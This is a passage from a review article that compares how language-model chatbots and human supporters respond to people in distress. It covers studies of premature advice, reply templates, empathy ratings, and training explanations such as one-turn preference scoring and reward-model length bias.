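The therapists also read the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika, without knowing which was which. One objected that the chatbots gave advice about a relationship without knowing whether it had begun last week or three years ago. Another said that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so a suggestion to reason with the parents would only show the client that the chatbot hadn't understood. The same therapist compared the chatbots' directive tone to that of trainees, who tell clients what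 to do because they want to help. This resembles Miller and Rollnick's account of the righting reflex.

The therapists, who had found the chatbots too directive about a family quarrel, found them too tentative when the person in the second scenario became suicidal. The therapists said that in such a situation they would drop their usual restraint, ask bluntly about plans and means, and tell the person to go to an emergency room. The chatbots became vaguer. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and only three of the seven chatbots ever gave a specific phone number to call. Counting suggestions would not reveal this problem, just as it would not for the frightened woman on Reddit whom GPT-4.1-nano advised to talk about boundaries.

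The main weakness is that the script was fixed, with the same next message whatever the therapist or chatbot had written, so their questions went unanswered. Any chatbot that might have given better advice after hearing an answer couldn't do so, and the study doesn't show whether the chatbots would have slowed down with a more responsive person. The sample was also small, with one conversation per chatbot per scenario. Among the techniques, the evidence is strongest for the differences in suggestions (p = 0.003) and requests for elaboration (p = 0.001). The difference in affirmation (p = 0.045) could easily be chance, since the researchers made eight such comparisons.

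It is also debatable whether a general assistant should behave like a therapist. Scholich and colleagues note that companies design assistants to provide information and solutions, so it is unsurprising that they respond differently from therapists. But the therapists' objection to giving advice about a relationship without knowing anything about it would apply equally to a friend.

### Caregivers on the day of a diagnosis

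Having the model talk to someone who responds to it, even a simulated person, avoids the problem of a fixed script. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) created seven fictional caregivers, all played by GPT-4.1. Each caregiver had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and none had family or friends for support. They differed in personality, coping style, resilience and how strongly they resisted being told what to do.

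Each caregiver talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2, for a total of 28 conversations of up to ten turns per side. The researchers ran the conversations between June and August 2026, but the models date from 2025. The models had only their providers' minimal default instructions, so consumer apps built on them may behave differently. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and counted several faults. One was premature problem-solving (the same thing as premature advice), defined as moving to solutions, advice or action plans before exploring the person's situation. The researchers also calculated a talk-to-listen ratio, the model's words divided by the caregiver's.

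| Average per conversation | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Medium | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature problem-solving | 1.00 | 0.71 | 4.29 | 0.71 |
| Rushing past emotion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generic claims to understand | 0 | 0.57 | 2.71 | 0 |
| Talk-to-listen ratio | 1.84 | 1.88 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| Words per reply | 313 | 354 | 587 | 276 |

All four models talked more than they listened, but they differed much more in how often they advised too soon. The paper's count of long replies implies that each model wrote about five replies per conversation, so Mistral Medium advised prematurely in nearly every reply, while the other three did so about once per conversation or a little less. In five of Mistral Medium's seven conversations, GPT-5.4 classified no replies as questions. Premature problem-solving is a failure that all four models share, as Fonseca and colleagues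 say, but the sixfold difference would matter more to a developer choosing between them.

The row of zeros is for "rushing past emotion", which means that the person has just disclosed something painful and the model moves on to a question, a solution or another topic without acknowledging it. GPT-5.4 found no instance of this in any of the 28 conversations. The models acknowledged people's feelings and then jumped to solutions, so the common complaint that chatbots ignore feelings and jump to solutions is half wrong about them. Instructing them to acknowledge feelings first would not fix the premature advice, because they already did that.

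A count of zero also depends on what the judge treats as acknowledgement. GPT-5.4 counted 2.71 generic claims of understanding per conversation with Mistral Medium, so some of that model's acknowledgement was evidently superficial, but GPT-5.4 classified none of it as rushing past emotion. A stricter judge might have found some cases, and no human checked the counts. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, one of the models it judged, though its judgements didn't obviously favour GPT-4.1.

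The talk-to-listen ratios would probably be higher with real people. Dividing the length of the replies by the ratios suggests that the simulated caregivers wrote roughly 150 to 190 words per message. A real caregiver typing on a phone in a hospital car park may write 20, and unless the model shortens its replies to match, the ratio will be much higher. Long replies are a particular burden in this situation, because acute stress makes it harder to take in new information. A ratio above one isn't a fault in itself, though, because a caregiver who asks in one line what the diagnosis means needs a longer answer.

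It is less clear whether the premature advice did any harm. GPT-5.4 estimated the caregivers' emotions from their first two and last two messages. Negative emotion fell by 0.51 points on a five-point scale with Mistral Medium, the most persistent adviser, and by 0.23 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models least likely to advise too soon, but the differences among the four models weren't reliable. Mistral Medium scored much lower than the others on a separate scale of support for the caregiver's sense of autonomy, competence and connection, with a net score of 1.73 against 3.52 to 4.16.

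Neither result is strong evidence of how the models' behaviour affects people, though the counts are better evidence of how the models behaved. GPT-4.1 wrote the caregivers' expressions of relief, and a model playing a distressed person may tend towards a calm ending whatever the other side says. The study had only seven caregivers, one scenario and no repeated runs, and Fonseca and colleagues call their statistics exploratory.

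### After the person has objected

Advising too soon matters less if the model stops when the person objects. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that GPT-5 held back less than the older GPT-4.1 across 30 scenarios, which were chosen to include users who signal that they don't want solutions. In four conversations that the paper describes in detail, GPT-5 nearly always opened with a well-judged sentence about the person's distress, then moved to bullet points, scripts or plans in the same reply. One user, Jerome, said in his second message that he didn't want a "huddle script". GPT-5 still gave him a three-step bulleted list in the third turn.

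GPT-4.1 stayed reflective for all three turns of the same conversations and ended by offering to keep listening. With Fonseca and colleagues' caregivers, it gave premature advice about once per conversation. Those conversations were longer, and a person facing a new diagnosis may seem to need practical help more urgently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The comparison with GPT-5 shows that a newer model can be quicker to give advice than an older one. But the researchers chose the scenarios to test restraint, so the results don't show how often GPT-5 overrides such wishes in ordinary use.

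*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on similar moments. In psychotherapy, a rupture is a point where the relationship between therapist and client becomes strained, perhaps because the client goes quiet, complains or rejects a suggestion. The researchers wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot, each with at least one rupture. In one, the chatbot suggests breaking assignments into smaller steps and the user firmly dismisses the idea.

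ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, all in their "thinking" modes, each chose one of ten repair strategies from a clinical manual and wrote the chatbot's next reply. Twenty-two mental health experts, including several trainees, each rated the replies for seven conversations. The average rating was 2.99 out of 5. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, but the overall difference between models wasn't statistically reliable.

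In interviews, the experts' most common concern was that the models moved too quickly from acknowledging the strain to trying to fix it, without engaging with what the person felt. One expert described a user who clearly wanted to tell the back story while the chatbot kept pressing its own plan. Lee and colleagues don't say how many experts raised the concern or how many replies it applied to, so the interviews don't show how often the problem occurred.

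All three models placed every rupture in the category that the researchers had assigned to it, while the experts agreed with those categories only 73% of the time. This doesn't show that the models are better clinicians, because the researchers had written the conversations to fit the categories and the models had the definitions in their prompts. The models had more trouble with how to respond. They mostly used the same few moves, while the experts tended to combine several, such as validating the person, explaining the reason for an exercise and then asking an open question.

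Only some of those favourites look like problem-solving. ChatGPT chose either to validate the person's defensiveness or to invite them to discuss their thoughts and feelings in 17 of the 21 conversations. Gemini chose to change the task or goal in 11, which sounds much more like problem-solving. The complaint may apply mainly to Gemini, or ChatGPT may have chosen a strategy that holds off on advice and then given advice too soon anyway. The study can't show which, because the interviews don't separate the models. Either way, a developer who has a model choose a support strategy before writing should check that the reply follows it.

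The task may have encouraged haste. The researchers asked each model to resolve a strained relationship in one message, while the experts said repair takes several. Several experts said the replies were reasonable as a first move, and some noted that none of them made the rupture worse. The experts also knew they were rating AI, and eight of the 22 viewed its use in counselling negatively, while five viewed it positively. Most importantly, nobody rated human therapists' replies on the same scale, so it isn't clear whether 2.99 is a poor score or one a competent stranger would also get.

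The models Lee and colleagues studied are the newest in the four main studies, but they are older than the strongest models in use in December 2026. GPT-5's performance compared with GPT-4.1's is a reason not to assume that later releases have fixed the problem.

### Models that mostly ask questions

*Move by Move* (2026), a study of how language models conduct psychotherapy, describes a tendency to hold back from advice rather than rush into it. In one of its examples, a client is nervous about setting piece rates because of what other people might think. Models wrote 18 candidate replies for the therapist, and 16 of them only asked questions. Several asked nearly the same question, such as what the worst outcome could be if the client went ahead.

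That study labels a reply "inquiry" only if it doesn't propose an action, teach a principle, build a skill, challenge the client or set a goal, so those 16 replies contained no advice. This is a single example, picked to illustrate the tendency, and it doesn't outweigh the counts from whole conversations. But it is a reason not to treat haste as a fixed trait of language models. In a setting like this one, an instruction to hold back advice and ask more questions would make the replies worse, because the client would get yet another question about the piece rates and still not know how to set one.

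## The usual shape of a single reply

The models in those conversations almost always acknowledged people's feelings and then gave advice, often in the same message. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, all responding to Reddit posts by people seeking support. They found that most of the models' replies follow one template, which opens with comfort and usually goes on to advice before the person can say more.

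### Comfort and advice in one message

The researchers identified ten "tactics" that a supportive reply can use and gave each a letter. The template includes seven: emotional expression (X), in which helpers voice their own reaction; paraphrasing (P), a form of reflection; validation (V); empowerment (E), which praises the person's strengths; advice (A); information (I); and reappraisal (R), which offers another way to see the situation. It leaves out asking questions, sharing one's own experience and offering personal help.

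Coders marked which words belonged to which tactic, turning each reply into a string of letters. They counted neighbouring repeats once, so six suggestions in a row make a single A. The researchers then searched the strings for patterns, which they wrote as regular expressions, a notation that programmers use for searching text. The template opens with this pattern:

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "one or none". Here is how the pattern fits an invented reply to the person who lost a job and hasn't told the family:

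| Words in the reply | Tactic | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | Emotional expression (X) | `X?` |
| "you've been carrying this alone all week." | Paraphrasing (P) | `[PV]+` |
| "It makes sense that" | Validation (V) | `[PV]+` |
| "you feel ashamed." | Paraphrasing (P) | `[PV]+` |
| "You're stronger than you think." | Empowerment (E) | `[XE]?` |
| "Try telling one person in your family this weekend, and apply for benefits on Monday." | Advice (A) | `[AIP]+` |
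| "Claims can take several weeks." | Information (I) | `[AIP]+` |

The string is XPVPEAI. The first three sentences of this reply sound attentive. By the end, the helper has given the writer a plan for the weekend but still doesn't know what there is to be afraid of.

In the first of two studies, this opening matched 88 to 92% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5, and 61% of replies from 27 people with psychology degrees. The full template continues with more comfort or reappraisal, then more advice and information, and so on. It matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the psychology graduates'. In the second study, it matched 60 to 83% of replies from three newer models but only 6% of highly rated Reddit comments. Part of that last gap exists because 68% of the Reddit commenters shared an experience of their own, which models can't honestly do.

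A reply can match the opening pattern without containing advice, because paraphrasing can also fill the pattern's last part. For example, "It makes sense that you feel ashamed" matches by itself, since it is validation followed by paraphrasing. In the second study, 87.9% of Llama 3.3's replies matched the opening, but only 54.6% contained advice and 19.6% contained information. More than one in eight of its replies therefore matched without containing advice or information.

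The rates for each tactic are better evidence about advice. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96.0% of replies and asked questions in 5.9%. The rates were 89.1% and 10.9% for Llama 3.1, and 99.0% and 0.9% for Qwen2.5. In one reply, to someone whose rage over a video game had led to self-harm, GPT-4 Turbo expressed sorrow, restated the problem, called the passion for the game understandable, and listed six numbered strategies. Deep breathing was second, jumping jacks third and professional help last. The model asked no questions, even about the self-harm.

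The psychology graduates, however, gave advice in 88.6% of their replies, so advice alone hardly distinguishes the models from people. The researchers asked the graduates to write as a close friend and told the models to act as a peer supporter, but neither could hear back from the poster, as in Feng and Magen's study, and this probably encouraged them to give advice. A chatbot in ordinary use can nearly always expect another turn, so it has less reason to put everything useful into one message.

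### Why the newer models gave less advice

Advice was much less common in the second study:

| Older and newer model | Replies with advice, first study | Replies with advice, second study | Average words, first study | Average words, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 96.0% | 55.2% | 234 | 179 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1% | 54.6% | 147 | 168 |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3 32B | 99.0% | 81.0% | 166 | 120 |

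The researchers changed the posts and the coder as well as the models, so the results don't establish that newer models had become more restrained. The first study used 101 posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel and mental health. The second used 1,000 posts from seven forums, including r/offmychest and r/confessions, where many people come to unburden themselves, which gives a helper less to solve than a quarrel with a flatmate does.

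Human coders labelled the first set of replies, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the second. Measured against human labels, Claude's F1 score for advice was 0.84 out of 1, better than for most other tactics. A reply counts as containing advice if it includes even one suggestion, so Claude would have to miss every suggestion in about two fifths of GPT-4o's replies to explain the whole fall in advice. This seems unlikely, though coding errors may account for some of the fall.

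Changes in the prompt are harder to rule out. The paper prints the writing prompt only for the first study, although it describes a 150-word limit for the models in both. Length alone doesn't explain the fall in advice, because Llama gave advice less often even though its replies grew longer, and Qwen's advice fell the least even though its replies shrank by the largest percentage.

The people in the second study also gave less advice than those in the first, which suggests that the change in posts may explain the fall. This is the best clue available, but it isn't conclusive because they were different people and unpaid. Giving the older models the new posts, with the same prompt and coder, would show how much the models themselves had changed. Without that test, the fall is weak evidence of progress, particularly since GPT-5 held back less than GPT-4.1 in the conversations with users who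 didn't want solutions.

### Replies of one to three sentences

Models' replies can look quite different when they have less room to write. *HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) took 300 unfinished conversations based on ESConv and had 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and a pool of 12 people each write the supporter's next message. A classifier then labelled the replies using a set of 15 support strategies.

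The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while the people used a wider mix. The difference was moderate. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for the people, 71 for the Llama models and about 80 for the GPT and Claude models. The human figure also pools 12 writers with different habits. They would look varied as a group even if each had one favourite response, so the result doesn't show that each person adapted to the conversation more than a model did.

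The evidence that models mostly comfort seems to conflict with the evidence that they advise too much, but the instructions explain at least some of the difference. Iyer and colleagues told the models to act as supportive listeners, acknowledge feelings and write one to three sentences. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' template, comfort comes first, so a reply that stops after three sentences may contain little else, while a 150-word reply has room for a plan. The same habit of comforting first could therefore produce both results, but neither study varied length alone, so this is only a plausible reading.

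If it is right, a strict word limit would reduce advice but wouldn't add questions, which were also lacking in the long replies that Scholich and colleagues collected. The writer who lost a job would get "I'm so sorry, that must be exhausting, and you're stronger than you think," which does no harm but doesn't help the model learn more about the situation. A developer who wants the model to ask questions has to include that in its instructions.

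The short replies still contained advice. In 20 of the conversations, the researchers used a language model to rewrite the person's messages to make them angry or resistant. The human supporters were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving. This is only a hint, because there were so few cases and a model wrote the anger, but it agrees with complaints from therapists and counselling experts that chatbots kept pressing their own plans.

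### Knowing when to say almost nothing

Sometimes even three sentences are too many. A counsellor may say only "I see" or "mm-hm" while a client is in the middle of a story. This minimal response shows that the counsellor is listening and lets the client continue.

In *When Less Is More*, Qi (2026) counted these responses, which include brief empathic remarks such as "that sounds difficult", in seven counselling datasets. They made up 4 to 5% of counsellors' messages in two datasets of typed counselling between humans, one Chinese and one Japanese, and about 21% in transcripts of spoken sessions in English. Four datasets generated by language models contained 74 of them among more than 900,000 counsellor messages.

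Qi then selected several hundred points in the human conversations where the counsellor had used a minimal response, and asked models to write the next message. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4, which Qi describes as a leading commercial model as of April 2026, never produced a minimal response in Chinese or Japanese. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, compared with five for the counsellors'. When Qi told it to prefer a minimal response while the client was still expressing feelings or experiences, it produced one in 97% of the Chinese cases and 82% of the Japanese ones. The same instruction raised the rate for Llama 3 8B, an older and much smaller model, from zero to 95% in English.

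Models can be brief when told to. Qi also concludes that they struggle to judge when brevity fits, and the zeros show that GPT-5.4 didn't choose it unprompted. But every test case came from a moment when a human counsellor had been brief, so a model that answered "I see" to everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the instructed models would give a longer reply when one is needed, for instance when the client asks a direct question or mentions a danger. A developer who adds such an instruction should test it on those moments too.

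The human counsellor's choice also may not have been the only good one. Qi notes that too many minimal responses can feel mechanical or irritating, and the experiment didn't follow any conversation to see whether they helped. Minimal responses may matter less in a chat app than in speech, because someone who presses "send" has usually finished a thought and may be disappointed to get two words back. The low rate in typed counselling suggests that human counsellors use them sparingly there too.

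### People combine strategies too

Human supporters sometimes use several strategies in one reply, so a chatbot reply that both comforts and advises is not necessarily a mistake. The supporters in ESConv chose one strategy for each message but could send several messages before the other person answered. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, joined these messages and found that 2,525 of 13,767 human turns, or 18%, used more than one strategy, and one turn used seven. A newer count by Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, gives nearly the same share, 17.7%.

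The mix of elements in the human replies also matters. In an example that Zhu and colleagues take from the dataset, the supporter describes their own struggles and how they coped, reassures the other person, and ends with a question. The supporter offers a lot but also invites the person to say more. A model's reply that ends with six suggestions mainly leaves the person to accept or reject them.

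Bai and colleagues also had language models write whole turns, telling them they could use one strategy or several. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 combined strategies more often than the human supporters and averaged about 50 words per reply, compared with about 20 for turns in the dataset. Most of the models frequently asked questions and made suggestions, and DeepSeek-R1 did both more often than people. Earlier studies, which asked for one strategy at a time, found that models rarely made suggestions.

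That contrast fits the results from HEART. Models tend to offer comfort when limited to one strategy and to add advice when they can use more. DeepSeek-R1 also added questions, so the rarity of questions in replies to Reddit posts can't be a fixed property of models. People commonly combine strategies too, but models stand out for how often and at what length they do it, and for how many of their replies follow the same order.

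Limiting a model to one strategy per turn could even make it less helpful. Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, one to use a single strategy per turn and the other to use several. Each copy then talked to GPT-5, which played a distressed person and also judged whether the person's distress had eased enough within ten turns. The single-strategy copy succeeded in 18 of 130 conversations and the other in 23. The difference is small and the people were simulated, but the result doesn't support a one-strategy rule. It would make more sense to let a model pair acknowledgement with a question and keep suggestions for later.

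### Why readers rate these replies as more empathic

Readers like the usual reply. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, 500 people rated replies without knowing who or what had written them. The three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the psychology graduates. Other studies show the same pattern. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans, and Gueorguieva and colleagues report its pooled estimate as g = 0.54 across 19 effect sizes, all favouring AI.

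Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, 0.54 means that the average AI reply scores higher than about 70% of human replies and lower than the other 30%.

Length is one possible reason. Readers may take a long message as a sign of effort, and the six raters in Bai and colleagues' study, who all had a background in psychology, said that they tended to give higher scores to long, comprehensive replies. They scored DeepSeek-R1's replies 5.60 out of 7 overall, GPT-4o's 5.28 and the human supporters' 4.42. But length can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote shorter replies than the psychology graduates and still received higher ratings. In HEART, where both sides wrote one to three sentences, human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's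 in 35.8%. (Hippocratic AI, the company that led the study, had its own model among those tested.)

Consistency probably matters more. Nearly every model reply restates the person's situation and tells them their feelings make sense, which is the part of a reply that readers most easily recognise as empathy. People sometimes skip this because they forget, or are blunt, tired or in a hurry. Iyer and colleagues likewise attribute some of the models' appeal to their polite, fluent and even tone. This consistency also fits the simulated caregivers' zero count for rushing past emotion.

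None of this shows that readers like the advice. They scored whole replies, so a high score could come from the comfort alone, and the same opening followed by one good question might have scored just as well. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains the high ratings, but their comparison between writers doesn't separate the template's effect from that of everything else in the models' prose.

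The preference also depends on who readers think wrote the reply. Ong and colleagues report that people rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it, and that they still tend to prefer empathy from a human even if they have to wait for it. Chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, so blind ratings may overstate how comforted they feel. But users also get benefits that raters don't see. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong points out that a chatbot is available at 2 a.m. and doesn't get tired.

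### What a rating of one message misses

A high rating for one message is weak evidence that its advice didn't come too soon, because the rater usually knows only what the model knew. "Try telling one person in your family this weekend" looks sensible after the first message from the person who lost a job, but it looks reckless once the person adds that a brother told their mother a similar secret and she told everyone by Sunday. A rater who hasn't read about the brother can't mark the advice down for ignoring him.

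Raters are also likely to undervalue a good question, because a test of single messages ends before the person's answer can improve the advice. The rater sees one reply that offers practical help and one that doesn't. Raters who see the earlier conversation, as they did in HEART, can notice some advice that ignores what the person has already said, but they still can't see what happens next.

In HEART's ranking, the original supporters' messages from ESConv came last, behind all 16 models, yet they came from conversations in which people's distress fell by almost two points on a five-point scale. This isn't a fair test, since Liu and colleagues used improvement as a criterion for keeping conversations in the dataset, and a model might have helped those people more. Still, messages that look poor individually can evidently belong to conversations that go well.

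Looking at single messages also misses how often models repeat themselves across a conversation. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 322 emotional conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 70B for the same ten tactics. The models gave advice in 64 to 89% of their messages. They asked questions in 25 to 34%, compared with 42% for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations. A model that used a tactic in one message had a 0.50 to 0.56 chance of using it again in the next, compared with 0.27 for people.

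A tactic that appears in most messages will often reappear by coincidence, so Zhan and colleagues also checked how often each tactic appeared when the previous message had lacked it. A tactic's presence in the previous message had little effect on whether human supporters used it next, but a large effect for the models. The models are old, and the two sets of conversations had different users, so the exact gap may not hold for current chatbots. But repetition does seem to matter to users, since those whose chatbot repeated its tactics more were somewhat less willing to talk to it again (a correlation of −0.29). A rater who sees only the first "That makes complete sense, here are some things to try" may well rate it highly, without knowing that the next four messages were much the same.

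## Why models rush to solutions

Nobody has shown for certain why language models give advice so readily. There are five plausible explanations: training rewards whichever reply looks best at that moment, raters and reward models give higher scores to long and cheerful text, the models' training text contains a lot of advice, models treat distress as a problem to solve, and a chatbot can't respond with silence. Several of these could be true at once.

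### Scoring one reply at a time

Chiu and colleagues suggest that RLHF probably caused the heavy problem-solving they found, because it trains models to help people with tasks and give advice. They didn't test this explanation.

Raters in RLHF, like those in tests of single messages, usually don't see what happens after the reply they judge, so they may undervalue a reply that asks a good question.

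Suppose a rater scores replies to the person who lost a job and hasn't told the family. One model opens with a plan, and the other asks what the writer is afraid would happen if they knew. Here are invented scores out of 10 for each model's next four replies:

| | First reply | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with advice | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 22 |
| Opens with a question | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 28 |

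The plan scores 8 at first because it is practical, compared with 5 for the question, which offers no help yet. The writer then explains that their father once threw a brother out for losing a job. The model that said "tell your family tonight" has to withdraw that advice and look for another plan, while the model that asked can suggest confiding in a sister first, then help with the wording. The question finishes with a total of 28 to the plan's 22, so training on the total favours asking, but training on the first score favours giving advice.

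The question scores higher only because the plan was wrong. If the writer had a kind spouse and some savings, the plan might score 8 every time, for a total of 32. Assuming the question scores 28 either way, opening with advice scores higher on average whenever the advice has more than a 60% chance of fitting. One-turn scoring would favor the advice even if that chance were 10%, as long as the advice looked sensible to the rater.

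Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, make this argument about ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "football", which could mean more than one sport. They suspect that raters prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question. They didn't measure raters' preferences, but they tested a remedy. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, and they assigned preferences only after the model had replied again. Three small Llama and Gemma models trained this way scored 4 to 5% higher on a measure of correct answers than the same models trained on ordinary one-turn preferences.

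Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead by having a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward was the average score of the whole conversations that resulted. The score combined task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for making the user read and write a lot.

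One of their examples closely resembles the invented one. A user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides finished code but assumes the user also wants to remove punctuation and common words. The other asks about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the finished code, although it was wrong. The reply that asked questions scored much higher when the score included two or three more turns.

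Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B, then had 201 people write documents with one of several assistants. The training raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% sooner than with the original model. But the training also raised the share of clear requests that the model answered with a needless question, from about 10% to 28% on a separate test.

Both experiments show that models ask more when their rewards depend on later turns. They don't show that one-turn rewards made ordinary models ask less, and neither involved anyone in distress. It is also much easier to score whether a program works than whether a conversation about shame went well.

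### Before and after preference training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They had models write the supporter's next message at each point in 100 ESConv conversations, then used GPT-4 to classify the messages. The models included several versions of Llama 7B, from the base model, which has learned only to continue text, to versions trained on people's preferences by two methods, DPO and PPO.

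| Who wrote the supporter's messages | Messages classified as follow-up questions |
|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% |
| Llama 7B, base model | 15.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 15.2% |
| After instruction tuning and DPO | 11.2% |
| After instruction tuning and PPO | 12.1% |

Instruction tuning barely changed how often the model asked questions, and preference training lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. This only partly supports the RLHF explanation, because the base model already asked little more than half as often as people did, and preference training accounts for about a quarter of the final gap between model and human. The drop is also not much bigger than the margins of error for other models in the study, which were two to three points. But a second model, Mistral 7B, showed a similar drop, from 20.0% to 16.0%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

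OpenAI's models differed more. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which the company trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of messages, about as often as people do. The chat version of GPT-3.5 asked them in 10.8%. The newer training probably reduced the questions, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show which part of it was responsible.

Shaikh and colleagues also searched UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, for questions and found at least one in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on these data would slightly discourage a model from asking questions. However, a language model supplied the preferences, so the difference doesn't show what people like.

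None of these figures measures advice, so a model that asks fewer questions might be offering more comfort rather than more advice. Preference training also can't be the whole explanation, because chat models that have presumably all had some form of it behave very differently. With the simulated dementia caregivers, Mistral Medium advised too soon six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much must depend on which replies the training rewards.

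### What raters and reward models like

Even when raters try to judge substance, they may favour replies that are long, well organised and upbeat. If so, a list of six encouraging suggestions is an easy way to please them, and a reward model trained on their choices may exaggerate this preference.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found such exaggeration in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as length or the use of a list. Four reward models and three chat models acting as judges chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two replies had a list, people had chosen that reply 65.5% of the time.

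Those two figures for lists come from different sets of replies, so the gap between them doesn't measure the exaggeration. When people judged the rewritten pairs, they disagreed with the reward models about lists only around 15% of the time, so people seem to like lists too. They disagreed more than half the time about vagueness, meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones. "Exercise, try deep breathing, talk to someone you trust" is vague in this way. But the questions in the study were about subjects such as the benefits of exercise, and someone who asks about those may like a list more than someone who has just lost a job would.

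*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets, UltraFeedback and PRISM, the second of which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. In both, the preferred replies were more positive in tone and closer in meaning to the prompt, and the differences were larger in PRISM. The study did not measure advice. A reply that kindly restates someone's situation is positive and close to the prompt, so the result explains the models' comforting openings at least as well as the suggestions that follow. With almost 650,000 replies, even tiny differences would be statistically significant. Bian and colleagues describe the link between these preferences and models' behaviour as a correlation.

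Chat logs provide some evidence about length. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns. They connect this to earlier criticism that reward models favour long replies. In a different dataset, people who played the assistant gave more than was asked for in 5% of turns, but they asked for clarification in only 2%, the same rate as the chatbots. So in everyday tasks, chatbots seem to differ from human assistants mainly in how much extra they provide.

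Other evidence suggests that these tastes are weaker than the reward models' behaviour implies. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the replies people chose were slightly longer and more positive than those they rejected, but length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set built entirely from cases in which people rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Researchers were still correcting reward models for missing such choices in September 2026.

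People may not reward advice when they are asked to judge the empathy of a whole conversation. Kumar and colleagues showed independent raters pairs of conversations from their experiment and asked which was more empathic. The raters tended to agree with a scoring system that penalises unsolicited advice. The system also rewards questions and validation, so the raters may have been responding to those instead. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people always prefer advice. A company may train different habits into a model depending on whether it asks raters which reply is more helpful or which listener understood better.

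### Advice in the training text

Models first learn to write from human text, and people give each other a lot of advice. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the tactics the psychology graduates used most were also the ones the models used most, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers reason that the models must have learned their usual template from people, since some people also write that way.

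The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they compare only ten tactics, several of which were rare in every group. Models also follow the template about twice as consistently as the graduates did. The template could have come from human text, but something else must explain why models use it so uniformly.

*Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), a study of models trained on Reddit peer support, describes that support as a mixture of advice, validation, disclosure and shared experience. If training teaches a model to leave out personal stories, advice may make up a larger share of its replies, though this is only a guess.

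Models can learn to make suggestions from examples. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025), researchers trained a model towards reference replies that emphasised relevant experiences and practical solutions, and it scored higher than most comparison models on suggestions. But the researchers chose those replies for a later stage of training, so we can infer little from the result about the much larger and more varied text that a model learns from first.

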